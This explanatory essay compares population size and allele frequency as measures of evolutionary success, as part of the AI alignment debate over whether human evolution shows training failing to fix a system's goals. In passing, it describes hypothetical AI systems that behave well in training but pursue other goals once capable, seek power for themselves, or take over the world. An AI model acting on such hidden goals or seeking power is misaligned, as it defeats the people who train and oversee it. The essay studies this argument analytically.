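# Population size and allele frequency as measures of evolutionary success

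## Two ways to measure reproductive success

Population size and allele frequency are two measures of evolutionary success. Population size is the number of individuals of a species alive at one time. An allele is one of the alternative versions of a gene found at the same place in the genome, and its frequency is the share of all copies of that gene, from 0 to 1, that are this version. Biologists have used both measures since the 1920s. Recently, writers on artificial intelligence have disagreed about them. Some point to the eight billion people now alive as proof that evolution produced what it selected for, and find this reassuring about the training of AI. Others answer that natural selection changes the frequencies of competing alleles rather than selecting for population size, and that a species can multiply many times over without any of those frequencies changing.

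### The argument from evolution

Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting it towards behaviour they approve of. The worry is that a system that behaves well throughout training may still have other goals, and may pursue them once it is capable enough. Human evolution is our only example of a selection process that produced general intelligence, and the argument from evolution is based on it.

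Both sides now quote the wording of Nate Soares (2022) in *A central AI alignment problem*. Ancestral apes were selected for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success at getting copies of one's genes into later generations, through relatives as well as one's own children. The apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they were unable to reason about their genes. Their human descendants can, but they did not switch to acting on that reasoning. "Instead, they invent condoms," Soares writes. He expects the same break in AI. At some point, which he calls the "sharp left turn", a system's skills start to work far outside the situations it was trained in, but the good behaviour that developers saw in training fails to carry over.

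Soares also offers a mechanism in which many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, so training hard enough on any mix of them tends to produce general competence. He sees nothing comparable drawing a system's goals towards those of its developers, because a system can be generally competent in pursuit of many different goals. He sees the same pattern in clever humans, who are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but not at all eager to replace their liking for good meals with a calculation of the reproductive payoff.

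In 2025 Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, made the case again for general readers in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes one of the book's examples, the sweetener sucralose. Prehistoric people who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive, and their descendants inherited a liking for the taste of sugar. Modern chemistry now lets people satisfy that liking with a substance that contains no energy. An AI that developers train to win human approval might likewise end up pursuing something as far from human welfare as sucralose is from sugar.

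The obvious retort is that plenty of people want children. Yudkowsky and Soares take it up in *A lot of people want kids*, part of the book's online supplement. They note that sperm and egg banks have to pay their donors, and that most tyrants in history did not use their power to father thousands. Then they propose a thought experiment. Suppose a treatment replaced all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, left the child's personality alone, and gave immunity to every illness. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that many parents would be thrilled and that the treatment would in time become universal. If so, what parents love is the child, and the genome was only ever along for the ride. (Some readers will doubt that forecast. The evidence from sperm banks doesn't depend on it.)

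In the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), the pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre defends the argument that they are: a process selected very hard for X, and the optimiser it built ended up trying to do Y. The argument does not involve population size. Jacob Cannell introduces it when he replies to the argument in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), where he judges the result by roughly the number of copies of human genes, not by what people think or want. On that count, humans stand more than four orders of magnitude above a typical great ape. TekhneMakre objected in the comments that evolution promotes genes that raise their *relative* frequency, and that people plainly fail to maximise this, often knowingly. Cannell considers the choice of definition a nitpick that does not affect his argument. Whether he is right depends partly on how much the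 two measures can differ, which a little algebra can show.

### Alleles, drift and fitness

Humans carry two copies of most genes, one from each parent, so eight billion people hold about sixteen billion copies of a typical gene. If 1.6 billion of those copies are allele A, A has a frequency of 0.1. An allele reaches fixation when its frequency is 1, meaning that no other alleles of the gene remain in the population.

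Allele frequencies change through genetic drift as well as selection. Drift is the change that comes from chance differences in who reproduces, and it can outweigh selection in small populations or when a new mutation has only one carrier. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, illustrate this with a simulated population of 20 in which a mutation with a 12.5% advantage keeps reappearing. Each new mutant has only about a one-in-four chance of reaching fixation, and the rest are lost by chance even though selection favours them. For those that reach fixation, the paper's formula gives an average time of about 24 generations.

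Fitness is harder to define because geneticists use the word for several different things, as Orr (2009) observes in *Fitness and its role in evolutionary genetics*. Discussing the dispute about human numbers requires the following terms.

*Absolute fitness* (W) is the number of surviving offspring that a carrier of a given genotype can expect to have over one complete life cycle. For organisms that reproduce by copying themselves, this is also the factor by which the number of carriers multiplies in one generation. W = 2 means the number doubles, W = 1 means it stays the same, and W = 0.5 means it halves. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* defines absolute fitness more generally, as any number that suffices to predict a genotype's abundance a short time ahead. Fitness is an expected value, so it describes a class of individuals rather than any one of them. The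 biologist John Maynard Smith imagined the first human infant with a gene for levitation being struck by lightning in its pram. This bad luck would not show that the gene had low fitness.

*Mean fitness*, written W̄, is the average of W over the whole population, with each type weighted by its share.

*Relative fitness*, w, is a genotype's absolute fitness divided by that of a reference, either another genotype or the population mean. The *selection coefficient*, s, is the proportional difference in fitness between two genotypes. If carriers of A average 2.2 surviving offspring and carriers of B average 2.0, A has a fitness of 1.1 relative to B, and s = 0.1.

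*Inclusive fitness* comes from a 1964 paper by the British biologist W. D. Hamilton. It combines an individual's own reproduction with its effects on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by how likely they are to carry the same alleles. A full sibling has an even chance of carrying the same copy of a rare allele. An allele can therefore spread if it makes its bearers give up one child so that their siblings raise three more, since three nieces or nephews count as one and a half children. To avoid double counting, the measure leaves out the help that an individual receives from others.

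Both camps in the AI dispute talk about inclusive genetic fitness but measure it differently. In the dialogue, Cannell starts from the genes shared between relatives and extends the count to ever larger groups, until it includes the whole species. TekhneMakre means how common an organism's genes become in the next generation. Hamilton's concept seems closer to TekhneMakre's use. Under it, help to others counts toward an allele's success only to the extent that carriers of that allele receive more of the help than everyone else. Help that benefits everyone equally increases the population but doesn't change the frequency of any allele.

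### One generation of selection

The simplest case has haploid organisms, which carry a single copy of each gene, and two types, A and B. Let n_A and n_B be their numbers, N the total, and p = n_A / N the frequency of A. Assume that the population is large enough for drift not to matter, and ignore new mutations. One generation later the numbers are

n_A′ = W_A · n_A  and  n_B′ = W_B · n_B.

The new total is

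N′ = W_A · n_A + W_B · n_B = N · [p · W_A + (1 − p) · W_B] = N · W̄,

because the expression in square brackets is the mean fitness. Divide the new number of A by the new total, and the new frequency is

p′ = (W_A · n_A) / (N · W̄) = p · W_A / W̄.

So an allele's share rises when its carriers do better than the average and falls when they do worse. Subtracting p from both sides gives the size of the change:

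p′ − p = p · (1 − p) · (W_A − W_B) / W̄.

If the two types have equal fitness the change is zero, however many offspring they both have.

Now multiply every W by the same number k. This could stand for a run of good harvests, a vaccine or a plague, provided that it helps or harms both types in equal proportion. The mean gets multiplied by k along with everything else, so that

p′ = p · (k · W_A) / (k · W̄) = p · W_A / W̄,

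exactly as before. The total, meanwhile, becomes k · N · W̄. Whatever scales everybody's reproduction together shows up in full in the headcount and cancels out of the frequencies.

Humans are diploid, and sex shuffles alleles into new combinations every generation. Geneticists therefore assign each allele the average fitness of the combinations it appears in. When that average replaces W_A, the equation keeps its form and k still cancels.

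### The same shift in a growing and a shrinking population

The population starts with 100 carriers of A and 900 carriers of B, so A's frequency is 10%. The table shows what happens to them over one generation under four pairs of fitness values. Fractional counts are averages.

| Case | W_A | W_B | A afterwards | B afterwards | Total | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing, A fitter | 2.2 | 2.0 | 220 | 1,800 | 2,020 | 10.89% |
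| Constant, A fitter | 1.089 | 0.990 | 108.9 | 891.1 | 1,000 | 10.89% |
| Shrinking, A fitter | 0.55 | 0.5 | 55 | 450 | 505 | 10.89% |
| Growing, no difference | 2.0 | 2.0 | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 | 10.00% |

Allele A more than doubles in number in the growing population and loses almost half its copies in the shrinking one. Its share rises from 10% to 10.89% in both because its carriers are 10% fitter than their rivals. In the bottom row, everyone has two surviving offspring, so A doubles in number without any selection and its share stays the same.

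Counting copies, as Cannell does, ranks these outcomes very differently from counting shares. By copies, A does best in the top row (220), nearly as well in the bottom row (200), and badly in the shrinking population (55). By shares, A does equally well in all three cases where it is fitter and gains nothing in the bottom row. The choice of definition therefore matters in general, though it could still turn out not to matter for humans if they scored well on both measures.

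The gap widens with time. The ratio of A to B is multiplied by 1.1 each generation in both populations, so after ten generations A makes up about 22.4% of each. By then the growing population has about 1.19 million members, while the shrinking one has a single member on average, so percentages mean little there. If the growing population continues to grow, A exceeds 50% in the 24th generation.

### From absolute to relative, but not back

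The relative fitness of each type can be calculated from the absolute fitnesses by division, but absolute fitness can't be calculated from relative fitness alone. A relative fitness of 1.1 could come from absolute fitnesses of 2.2 and 2.0, or of 0.55 and 0.5. Calculating the absolute values also requires an assumption about how the population's size changes. Smith and colleagues give the usual one, that the size stays constant. Each type's absolute fitness is then its relative fitness divided by the mean relative fitness. This gives the figures for the constant population. With w = 1.1 for A and 1 for B, the mean is 1.01, so A's absolute fitness is 1.1 / 1.01, or about 1.089. If the population is growing exponentially instead, the same relative fitnesses correspond to different absolute ones.

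Population geneticists have long used both kinds of fitness. J. B. S. Haldane, one of the field's founders, used expected absolute numbers of offspring to calculate the probability that a new beneficial mutation survives its first generations. He assumed a resident population that just replaces itself (W = 1) and a mutant with W = 1 + s, and found that the mutant line escapes extinction with a probability of about 2s. The Wright–Fisher model, which became a standard tool, instead uses expected shares of the next generation's gene pool.

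According to Smith and colleagues, geneticists had a practical reason to prefer shares. A type with a fixed W above 1 would grow exponentially without limit, but in real populations crowding pushes W back down. Haldane's approach works while the mutant is rare and is seldom used for anything else. Models built on relative fitness avoid the difficulty by tracking only shares, with population size as an input chosen by the modeller. This makes it easier to predict which allele will win but harder to predict whether the species will last.

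## The case for counting people

Jacob Cannell thinks the dispute depends on whether a species survives and in what numbers. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* he treats evolution as an optimiser, a process that pushes the world towards outcomes that score highly on some scale. He argues that once humans became intelligent, their score probably rose faster than any other species' ever had. Writers on AI usually cite human evolution as a case where alignment failed, but he thinks it is a case where alignment succeeded.

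### The score and its zero point

Cannell's scale gives extinction a score of 0 and a mild success, the expected result for a typical great ape species, a score of 1. There are between 100,000 and 300,000 chimpanzees and eight billion humans, so humans are roughly 27,000 to 80,000 times as numerous. This is consistent with his figure of more than four orders of magnitude.

Whether the score is zero matters more to Cannell's argument than how large it is. People fear that developers will train an AI system for human purposes, that the system will end up with other purposes, and that humanity will die out. The biological equivalent would be a species that evolved powerful brains and then disappeared because its members lost interest in reproducing. If that happened often, Cannell argues, we should find traces of it in the ground, such as the ruined cities of some ancient relative of the elephant,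 or clever dinosaurs that suddenly vanish. Nobody has found any such traces, and humans multiplied after evolving powerful brains.

He admits a selection effect. Only a species that survived can ask whether survival is likely, so human survival alone is weak evidence that it is, and his argument depends partly on the absence of ruins from earlier civilisations. A commenter on the post offered two other explanations for that absence. Intelligence may be so rare that no earlier species had the chance to fail, or intelligent species may leave biology behind so quickly that there is only ever one transition to observe, and humans are now in the middle of it. This objection seems right. If no species before humans built a technological civilisation, the lack of earlier failures isn't evidence that survival is likely, and humans are the only case to learn from.

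Cannell doesn't insist on counting gene copies. In a footnote, he dismisses disputes over the definition and tells anyone whose measure makes humans a failure that "you have simply deluded yourself". In the comments he offers a more useful challenge, that a different definition matters only if humans would score near zero on it.

### Judging a proxy by its results

Soares complained that people pursue food and sex for their own sake and never switched to pursuing genetic fitness. Cannell calls this the "naive engineer fallacy", meaning criticising one component of a design while ignoring how well the whole performs. He thinks a brain that consciously calculated its reproductive payoff would perform badly. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, far too little to work out how each meal or friendship will affect the number of one's descendants. Drives that usually lead to the right result use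 less energy and work better. Such a drive is a proxy, something an agent pursues that tends to go along with the real target.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer peralice, reaches a similar view by way of the genome. Genes would have to specify a brain that reliably grows up to want something highly abstract, whatever environment it grows up in. Peralice thinks this is impossible, and so sees little significance in evolution's failure to do it. AI developers have an easier task in this respect, because they adjust the finished "brain" directly, whereas a genome only sets out how to grow one. (Peralice isn't defending Cannell's analogy, and would like both camps to stop arguing from evolution and look at how AI systems actually behave.)

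Cannell also argues that people pursue more than the proxies. He describes human drives as a defence in depth, made up of overlapping mechanisms that each fail in many people. Some people do seem to seek descendants deliberately. His examples are old noble families who talked of bloodlines, and men who go to great lengths to donate sperm, sometimes unpaid or at the risk of prison. He doesn't see contraception as evidence of a recent breakdown. He dates forms of the condom back at least 5,000 years and thinks people have probably always known some way to avoid pregnancy, yet the population grew.

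In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, his dialogue with TekhneMakre, Cannell gives the argument a formal shape. Let E be a function that scores any state of the world by evolutionary fitness, and B a function that scores it by what human brains want. In principle one could measure how well the two agree by comparing them over all possible states. In practice nobody can write B down, since it is complicated and varies from person to person. Cannell therefore looks at the outcome. With S₀ for the world about 10,000 years ago and S_T for the world today, the argument is

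S_T = opt(S₀, B)  and  E(S_T) = large,

where opt(S₀, B) means the world that results when brains spend all that time steering it towards what B scores highly. People remade the world according to their own wishes, and the remade world scores very highly on fitness. So, Cannell concludes, whatever gap there was between B and E had little effect.

The two lines rule out the possibility that pursuing B for 10,000 years drives E to zero, but they don't show how much higher E could have gone. If people who really wanted descendants had remade the world, E might have been a little higher or a thousand times higher, and a large E(S_T) is compatible with both. Cannell accepts this, since by success he means only that the outcome is far from extinction.

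Population counts also don't explain why the score is high. TekhneMakre argues that technology helps with nearly any goal, and that people with more power over their surroundings will, for a while, also be more numerous. Growth of that kind would show that people need food and medicine whatever their aims are. Cannell objects to "for a while" because he counts only what has already happened as evidence, and he says that calling the growth temporary assumes the catastrophe under dispute. TekhneMakre replies that people's stated wishes today are also evidence of that kind, and many people openly hope to move beyond DNA.

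In support of Cannell's post, a commenter suggested measuring a species by its total body mass, and noted that only cattle then rank above humans, because humans breed them for food. The high score of cattle is almost no evidence of whether their drives suit the modern world. Humans contribute more to their own numbers than cattle do to theirs, but the example shows that a high E can have a cause other than a close match between B and E. Drawing a conclusion about the brain from the score therefore requires a separate argument.

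### Why individual failures might not count

TekhneMakre's evidence of misalignment is mostly about individuals, such as men who never donate sperm and couples who could raise children but decide against it. Cannell considers this evidence irrelevant. In many species only a tiny fraction of individuals ever reproduce, and he estimates that more than half of women do and perhaps fewer than half of men. Selection requires these failures, because if every individual reproduced equally there would be nothing to select. He also thinks the reason for a failure doesn't matter, and treats an early death and a decision to stay childless as failures of different organs.

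TekhneMakre thinks the reason an organism leaves no offspring matters most, because the dispute is about what the products of selection try to do. A fish that a predator eats before it can spawn was not trying to do something else, but a healthy adult who chooses not to have children would have had more by trying. Cannell seems to be asking how things turned out for the species, and TekhneMakre seems to be asking what its members are trying to do.

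Cannell connects the two by arguing further that a population can be perfectly aligned even when nearly every member is almost completely misaligned. In the comments on the dialogue, he applies this to AI, arguing that if many agents share power and are on average even slightly aligned with humanity, the group approaches full alignment as the number of agents grows.

A simple model shows how this could work. Picture each agent's wishes as an arrow. A small part of it, of length 0.01, points towards the target, and the rest, of length 1, points in some direction that has nothing to do with the target and varies at random from one agent to the next. Measure alignment by the cosine of the angle between an arrow and the target, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for none. A single agent scores about 0.01. Now add up the arrows of N agents. The small parts all point the same way and add up to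 0.01 · N, while the random parts mostly cancel, so that their sum has a length of only about √N. The alignment of the whole group is then

0.01 · N / √((0.01 · N)² + N) = 1 / √(1 + 10,000/N).

This comes to about 0.71 for 10,000 agents and 0.995 for a million, so a million agents who are each almost indifferent to the target pull almost directly toward it as a group.

All of this depends on the deviations being independent. If every agent's arrow has a component of length 0.1 in the same wrong direction, those components add up as reliably as the good ones, and the group's alignment never gets above about 0.1, however many agents there are. Cannell gives a reason to expect independence among AI systems. He thinks they will diverge from human wishes mainly by seeking power for themselves, and each system's power is a different goal.

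The assumption that individual deviations cancel out looks much weaker for humans, because nearly everybody has the drives in Soares's argument. A taste for sweetness doesn't cancel out across a population, and neither does the enjoyment of sex without pregnancy. Averaging is a good answer to someone who points at a particular childless person, but a weak answer to the examples of sucralose and condoms, where the deviation is common to the species.

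Cannell also says the comparison with a species would not hold if one AI system suddenly took over the world. The better comparison would then be a single medieval person who gained control of everything by magic. He puts the chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on fitness at between 50% and 90%, which he considers far too risky. A reader asked whether he would be content with a lone superintelligence that cared about human welfare as much as a random human cares about having the most descendants possible, and he said he would not. He is optimistic because he expects many systems to share power.

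### Persistence as the thing selected

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, gives a broader version of the view in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024). She begins with the usual accusation that people who cared about spreading their genes would use today's wealth to raise families of fifty, but instead buy nice furniture and spoil their dogs. She grants that humans don't spread their genes especially well, but she thinks genes are only one instance of something more general. In her widest sense, natural selection favours whatever tends to exist, meaning things that come into being easily, last, and perhaps copy themselves. Ideas that stick in the mind, tools that are easy to copy, and the rocks at the bottom of a mountain all qualify.

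Grace thinks humanity looks promising when judged by existence. It could plausibly spread to other stars and galaxies, which very few things could ever do. It would do so guided by urges that suited the world of 200,000 BC, though one might have expected those urges to stop working by now. She adds that a species obsessed with its own survival would do even better, and that there is a large chance humans will destroy themselves.

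Commenters on her post raised several good objections. One argued that survival and expansion are useful for almost any goal, so it is no surprise that an intelligent species pursues them, and an AI that did the same would not be reassuring. Another argued that if selection for existence produces things that are good at existing, we should expect AI systems that are good at existing, which is different from doing what their developers trained them to do. A third argued that a universe that has run down to a uniform lukewarm gas is extremely persistent, so under the definition nearly any process would end up a success.

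The objection about usefulness seems the most damaging. Cannell's count at least measures reproduction, a specific thing that ancestral selection was connected with. Grace accepts survival of any kind as success. Humans can meet that standard much more easily, so meeting it tells us less about whether the thing selected has kept to the original aim. Her measure also gives different results from his. A species of ten thousand that lasts for a hundred million years does very well on persistence and poorly on a headcount, while humans, who are numerous and recent, have so far done the reverse.

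### Traits, molecules and the industrial boom

Peralice argues for a different correction to the target. Biologists use "gene" both for a stretch of DNA and for a unit of heredity, which makes offspring resemble their parents. Peralice calls the first the molecular gene and the second the Mendelian gene, after Gregor Mendel, who worked out the rules of inheritance before anyone knew what DNA did. It argues that selection works on the Mendelian gene.

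Making DNA takes an animal very few resources. If success meant having as many copies of the molecule as possible, animals could easily increase it by packing several spare genomes into every cell. They don't, and human red blood cells even discard their nuclei, DNA included. Extra copies of the molecule that never lead to extra offspring do nothing for fitness. For ordinary genes, the trait is what spreads, though a footnote allows for exceptions such as transposable elements, stretches of DNA that are copied to new places in the genome.

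This affects Yudkowsky and Soares's thought experiment, in which parents are happy to have all of a child's DNA replaced with other machinery. Peralice would presumably reply that if the child still has the family traits and can pass them on, the parents have propagated their genes in the only sense that selection favored. Most people want a future with people broadly like themselves, so peralice concludes that humans are somewhat aligned. But if the new machinery isn't heritable, the traits and the lineage end with that child, and parents who are happy anyway are still a problem for this view.

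If evolutionary success means spreading traits, the individual is the sensible unit to count, because even a large animal is only one carrier. Total body mass looks attractive as a measure if success instead means making more copies of DNA, since a large animal has more cells and therefore more DNA.

Peralice's boldest claim is that the supposed misalignment between human drives and reproductive success helped make the human population so large. People could have evolved to be far more obsessed with babies than they are. Peralice suspects that there would have been fewer such people in the end, because weaker reproductive drives left time and attention for other things, including the work that led to industrial civilisation and its enormous growth in population.

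A commenter who liked the rest of the post rejected this argument and asked how anyone could define such a thing, "let alone measure it". He pointed out that present birth rates are easy to measure, and that they show humans doing far better than chance but far worse than they could. He thought that whether to call this aligned was a matter of interpretation. peralice conceded that the argument was the most speculative in the post but defended it by describing a trade-off. Evolution could have produced a stronger drive and did not, so peralice reasoned that a stronger drive must have had drawbacks. One plausible drawback is that people would put less effort into keeping a community going and understanding their surroundings, which also help children survive.

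The trade-off is believable for the conditions in which the drives evolved, but it is harder to apply to the boom. Industry is only about ten generations old, and human drives took their present form long before that, so the benefits of factories and fertiliser cannot be what kept those drives moderate. If moderate drives did help bring about industrial growth, that was a lucky side effect, and the commenter is right that nobody can test this by rerunning history with parents who were keener to have children.

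### What a headcount has to assume

The case for counting people holds only if a species can have fitness and population size is the right measure of that fitness.

Cannell extends the group that shares genes to include everyone, calls the species a "geneset", and says that its fitness score is the one correct measure of alignment. Peralice is less insistent, and points out in a footnote that anyone who asks whether "humans" are aligned is already talking about the species as a whole. That is a fair reply to careless phrasing, but TekhneMakre can restate the complaint in terms of individual people, as he does in the dialogue, without mentioning the species.

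The biologists' definition of fitness only partly supports Cannell's argument. Fitness is an expected value, so one person's bad luck or odd choices don't lower it, much as he says. But geneticists average over the carriers of one genotype to compare them with the carriers of another, while Cannell averages over everybody. A species can play the role of a genotype only if it competes with other species as genotypes compete within it, and he does maintain that selection works among species too. One of Grace's commenters raised a different problem. Humanity as a whole is an evolving population, so saying that it is aligned with natural selection comes close to saying that natural selection is aligned with itself.

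Extreme cases provide a strong argument for counting people. Another commenter on Cannell's post imagined a gene that cuts a population from a million to ten while its own share rises to 100%. Measured by allele share, this is a perfect result, though most people would call it a disaster. If the last ten die as well, the gene's share is zero copies out of zero, which is undefined. A headcount gives the answers people expect, ten and then zero, which is a good reason to prefer it for measuring how a species is faring.

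Population size still doesn't measure selection, as Cannell's own account shows. His last defence is that, if the other drives fail too often, the genes of people who deliberately seek descendants will become more common. Those genes would spread because their carriers out-reproduce everyone else, whether the human population is growing or shrinking.

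## The case for counting allele shares

TekhneMakre's objection to Cannell is about this difference between carriers and everyone else. In the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he writes that the only thing evolution does is promote "genes that increase their RELATIVE FREQUENCY in the reproducing population". On this view, the human population of eight billion doesn't measure anything that natural selection favours.

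Cannell answered that some genes replicate more than others, so changes that raise a gene's count become more common, and that this gives evolution its direction. TekhneMakre replied by describing a hypothetical gene that spreads even though it lowers everyone's fertility. Cannell thought such a gene could fail in the long run, because selection also acts on larger groups and would work against it. They never agreed on how much selection on larger groups matters. TekhneMakre thinks selection within the gene pool accounts for nearly all of evolution, and says this is what people mean by "evolution" when they argue about misalignment.

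He also distrusts how Cannell arrives at his measure. If someone can pick out the most extreme result of any long search and say it was the target all along, no search could ever count as misaligned. I think this complaint is only half fair, not least because Cannell's measure could have given a bad result, since he would have counted extinction as failure. But Cannell still needs some reason, apart from the large population itself, to think that selection was pushing towards large populations.

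### Williams on species and numbers

Biologists now usually describe evolution as "change in gene ratios", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, the last chapter of his 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, George C. Williams credits the underlying theory to R. A. Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright, who had worked it out more than thirty years earlier. In his account, whether selection favours a gene depends only on how effective it is, on average, at producing individuals who can maximise its representation in future generations.

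Williams says little in the chapter about population size itself, but his view of species rules it out as a measure of evolutionary success. He regards a population as part of the environment in which selection happens, supplying mates, competitors and the other genes that any given gene interacts with. He thinks biologists are wrong to treat a population "as something adapted, rather than an environment to be adapted to". In his view, a species is not an adapted unit, and no mechanism exists to keep it going.

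Williams asks whether mammals have offspring to perpetuate the species or to maximise the representation of the parents' genes. He holds the second view. He calls this the most important question one can ask about mammalian reproduction, but admits that biologists have no established procedure for answering it. He objects, for example, to the biologist Amadon's remark that male birds with several mates can live dangerously because "males need not be as numerous as females". Williams argues that Amadon is taking the species' point of view, as if the birds had a collective interest in their numbers.

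Williams counts an effect as a function only if there is evidence that natural selection designed something to produce it, and a benefit to somebody isn't evidence of that. A biologist can therefore say that turtles come ashore in order to lay eggs, but not that lemmings go into the water in order to kill themselves. Groups need particular care because any collection has statistics. A herd of buffalo has an average weight, and so does a pound of peanuts, but neither is organised to have it. By this rule, the human population of eight billion is just the sum of many births and deaths until someone finds a mechanism whose function is to make humans numerous, and Cannell hasn't offered one.

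Richard Dawkins, whose book *The Selfish Gene* later brought this view to a wide audience, agrees. In *Foxes in the Show*, he discusses Williams and lists "Natural selection favours species that resist extinction" as a common error.

Sober and Wilson, in *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*, call Williams's book a landmark but disagree with him about group selection, the idea that some traits evolve because groups with them outlast or outgrow groups without them. Wilson (2024), in *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts*, maintains that adaptations above the level of the individual sometimes evolve, but only under special conditions. These disagreements with Williams are not enough to support Cannell's case. The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, applied the principles of natural selection to populations and species as well as to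 genes and organisms, but a population favoured by selection in his sense is one that gains on *other populations*, so its success is still a matter of shares.

Williams was modest about how long his theory would last. He compared it to John Dalton's atomic theory. All six of Dalton's postulates turned out to be wrong or inaccurate, but the theory was very useful because he had stated it precisely enough to test.

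### Does selection also raise the growth rate?

Fisher's best-known result, the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", seems to support Cannell. It equates the increase in a population's mean fitness with the genetic variance in fitness, a measure of how much fitness differs between genotypes. A variance can't be negative, so the theorem seems to imply that selection always makes a population fitter. If mean fitness is the factor by which a population multiplies, then selection would always push towards more individuals.

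In simple cases it does. Take the growing population from the earlier table, where 10% of individuals carry allele A with W = 2.2, the rest carry B with W = 2.0, and the mean is 2.02. The variance is

0.1 · 0.9 · (2.2 − 2.0)² = 0.0036.

With separate generations, the increase is the variance divided by the mean, or about 0.0018. This brings the mean to about 2.0218, and it keeps rising towards 2.2 as A spreads, so selection has made this population grow faster.

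But a population made up entirely of B would already double every generation. Selection accounts only for the difference between 2.0 and 2.2, so even here most of the growth in headcount has another source. The theorem also doesn't hold in general as a statement about growth. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* recounts how later geneticists found that mean fitness can fall under selection. This can happen through recombination, the shuffling of genes into new combinations, or when a genotype's fitness depends on how common it is, a case that *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* traces back to Wright. Faster growth is therefore a frequent by-product of selection, but sometimes selection leaves growth unchanged or slows it.

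### One allele's gain is another's loss

The frequencies of a gene's alleles add up to 1, so if one goes up by 0.03, the others must together go down by 0.03. Headcounts have no such constraint, since every allele can become more numerous at once.

Calling this a zero-sum contest, as people often do, can mislead. TekhneMakre uses the phrase for a species that has filled its niche, so that each additional survivor takes food or space from another. He concedes that in an unfilled niche evolution comes closer to selecting for gene count, though never for long. He doesn't need to concede this much. Lewontin points out that selection occurs even between two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use, if they divide at different speeds.

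Suppose that one strain doubles every 20 minutes and the other every 25, and that each starts with 1,000 cells. After 100 minutes there are 32,000 of the faster strain and 16,000 of the slower. The slower strain has multiplied sixteenfold without losing anything to its rival, and its share has fallen from a half to a third. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* gives the standard measure for such experiments. It tracks the ratio of the two numbers, and where the strains grow freely and don't interact, the selection coefficient is simply the difference between their growth rates,

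s = r₁ − r₂.

Adding the same amount to both growth rates changes the size of the culture but not s. The shares are therefore zero-sum by arithmetic, whether or not food is scarce. This matters for humans because their population has been growing for a long time.

The same arithmetic prevents a species from scoring well or badly as a whole. Take each type's fitness relative to the population mean, and average it over the population:

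p · W_A / W̄ + (1 − p) · W_B / W̄ = W̄ / W̄ = 1.

The result is 1 for a species that is filling the planet and 1 for a species in steep decline. (A biologist could instead compare today's population with some ancestral genotype kept as a reference, and the average could then differ from 1. That would measure adaptation since the ancestor, and shared growth would still cancel out of it.)

This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know how a species is doing. *Seeing the forest for the trees* tests a method for predicting how badly populations will fit a changed environment, and it warns that allele-frequency changes can only reflect relative fitness, whereas conservationists usually need to know whether numbers are falling. Cannell is right that extinction is a disaster however allele shares changed beforehand, but this measure wasn't designed to detect it.

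Fixed alleles are another problem for his count. The equation for one generation of selection, which also appears in *The rights and wrongs of rescaling in population genetics simulations* (2026), contains the factor 1 − p, the share of the other alleles. When everybody carries the allele, that factor is zero, so selection doesn't change the allele's share. The share can't rise any further, but it can fall if a mutation produces a new version that does better.

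Cannell says he is counting copies of "the human defining genes". Presumably these are the genes that make a human a human rather than a chimpanzee, and everyone mostly has the same versions of them. The number of copies has grown enormously with the population, but a version that was at 100% when there were a few million people is still at 100% now, so population growth can't raise its share of the human gene pool.

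### Four children instead of two

Comparing family sizes shows how the measures differ. If one person in a town of 1,000 couples carries the town's only copy of an allele, R, each of their children has an even chance of inheriting it, because a parent passes on one of their two copies of each gene at random. With two surviving children, the expected number of copies in the next generation is 1, and with four it is 2.

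| Surviving children of R's carrier | Surviving children of every other couple | Expected copies of R | Copies of the gene in the town | Share of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.0250% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 8,000 | 0.0250% |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4,004 | 0.0500% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 7,996 | 0.0125% |

If every couple has four children instead of two, the expected number of copies of every allele doubles, but each allele's share stays the same. If only the carrier has four, R's share almost exactly doubles. In the bottom row, the carrier still has two children, but R loses half its share because the neighbours have four.

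A larger family raises the share only of alleles that are more common in the couple than in the town. An allele that makes up half of the town's gene copies and two of the couple's four gains no share, on average, from their extra children. One large family also doesn't amount to selection, because the couple may have had four children for a reason unrelated to R, such as having a spare bedroom. Selection requires that carrying R affects how many children people raise, on average across its carriers.

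### What the charge of failure has to rest on

Suppose every couple in one town raises as many children as they can in order to spread their genes, while every couple in another has two children because they like having two, without thinking about their genes. The average relative fitness is 1 in both towns. If the couples within each town are all alike, allele shares in both towns change only through drift.

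The frequency measure therefore removes the optimist's evidence without supplying any evidence of failure. Cannell asked his critics whether they meant that humans are an evolutionary failure. Someone who counts allele shares can answer that the species as a whole has no score, so it has neither failed nor succeeded. This is also a problem for TekhneMakre, who says Cannell's whole argument is invalid because humans obviously fail to maximise the relative frequency of their genes. A table of allele frequencies could not show this about humans in general.

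His full sentence, which says that people fail to maximise their genes' frequency *given the opportunities available to them*, contains a workable test. It compares what a person did with what the same person could have done if everyone else's behaviour had stayed the same. In the town where everyone has two children, each couple that could have raised four has passed up the chance to double its share. All of them can fall short in this way, even though their average relative fitness is always 1. Nobody falls short in the town of maximisers, because nobody there could have raised more children.

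A headcount might distinguish these two towns better than allele shares would, since the maximisers will probably be more numerous if both towns have the same food and medicine. This is the best argument for Cannell's measure here. But we have no second population to compare with the real human one, so eight billion could be close to what a species of maximisers would have reached by now, or far below it.

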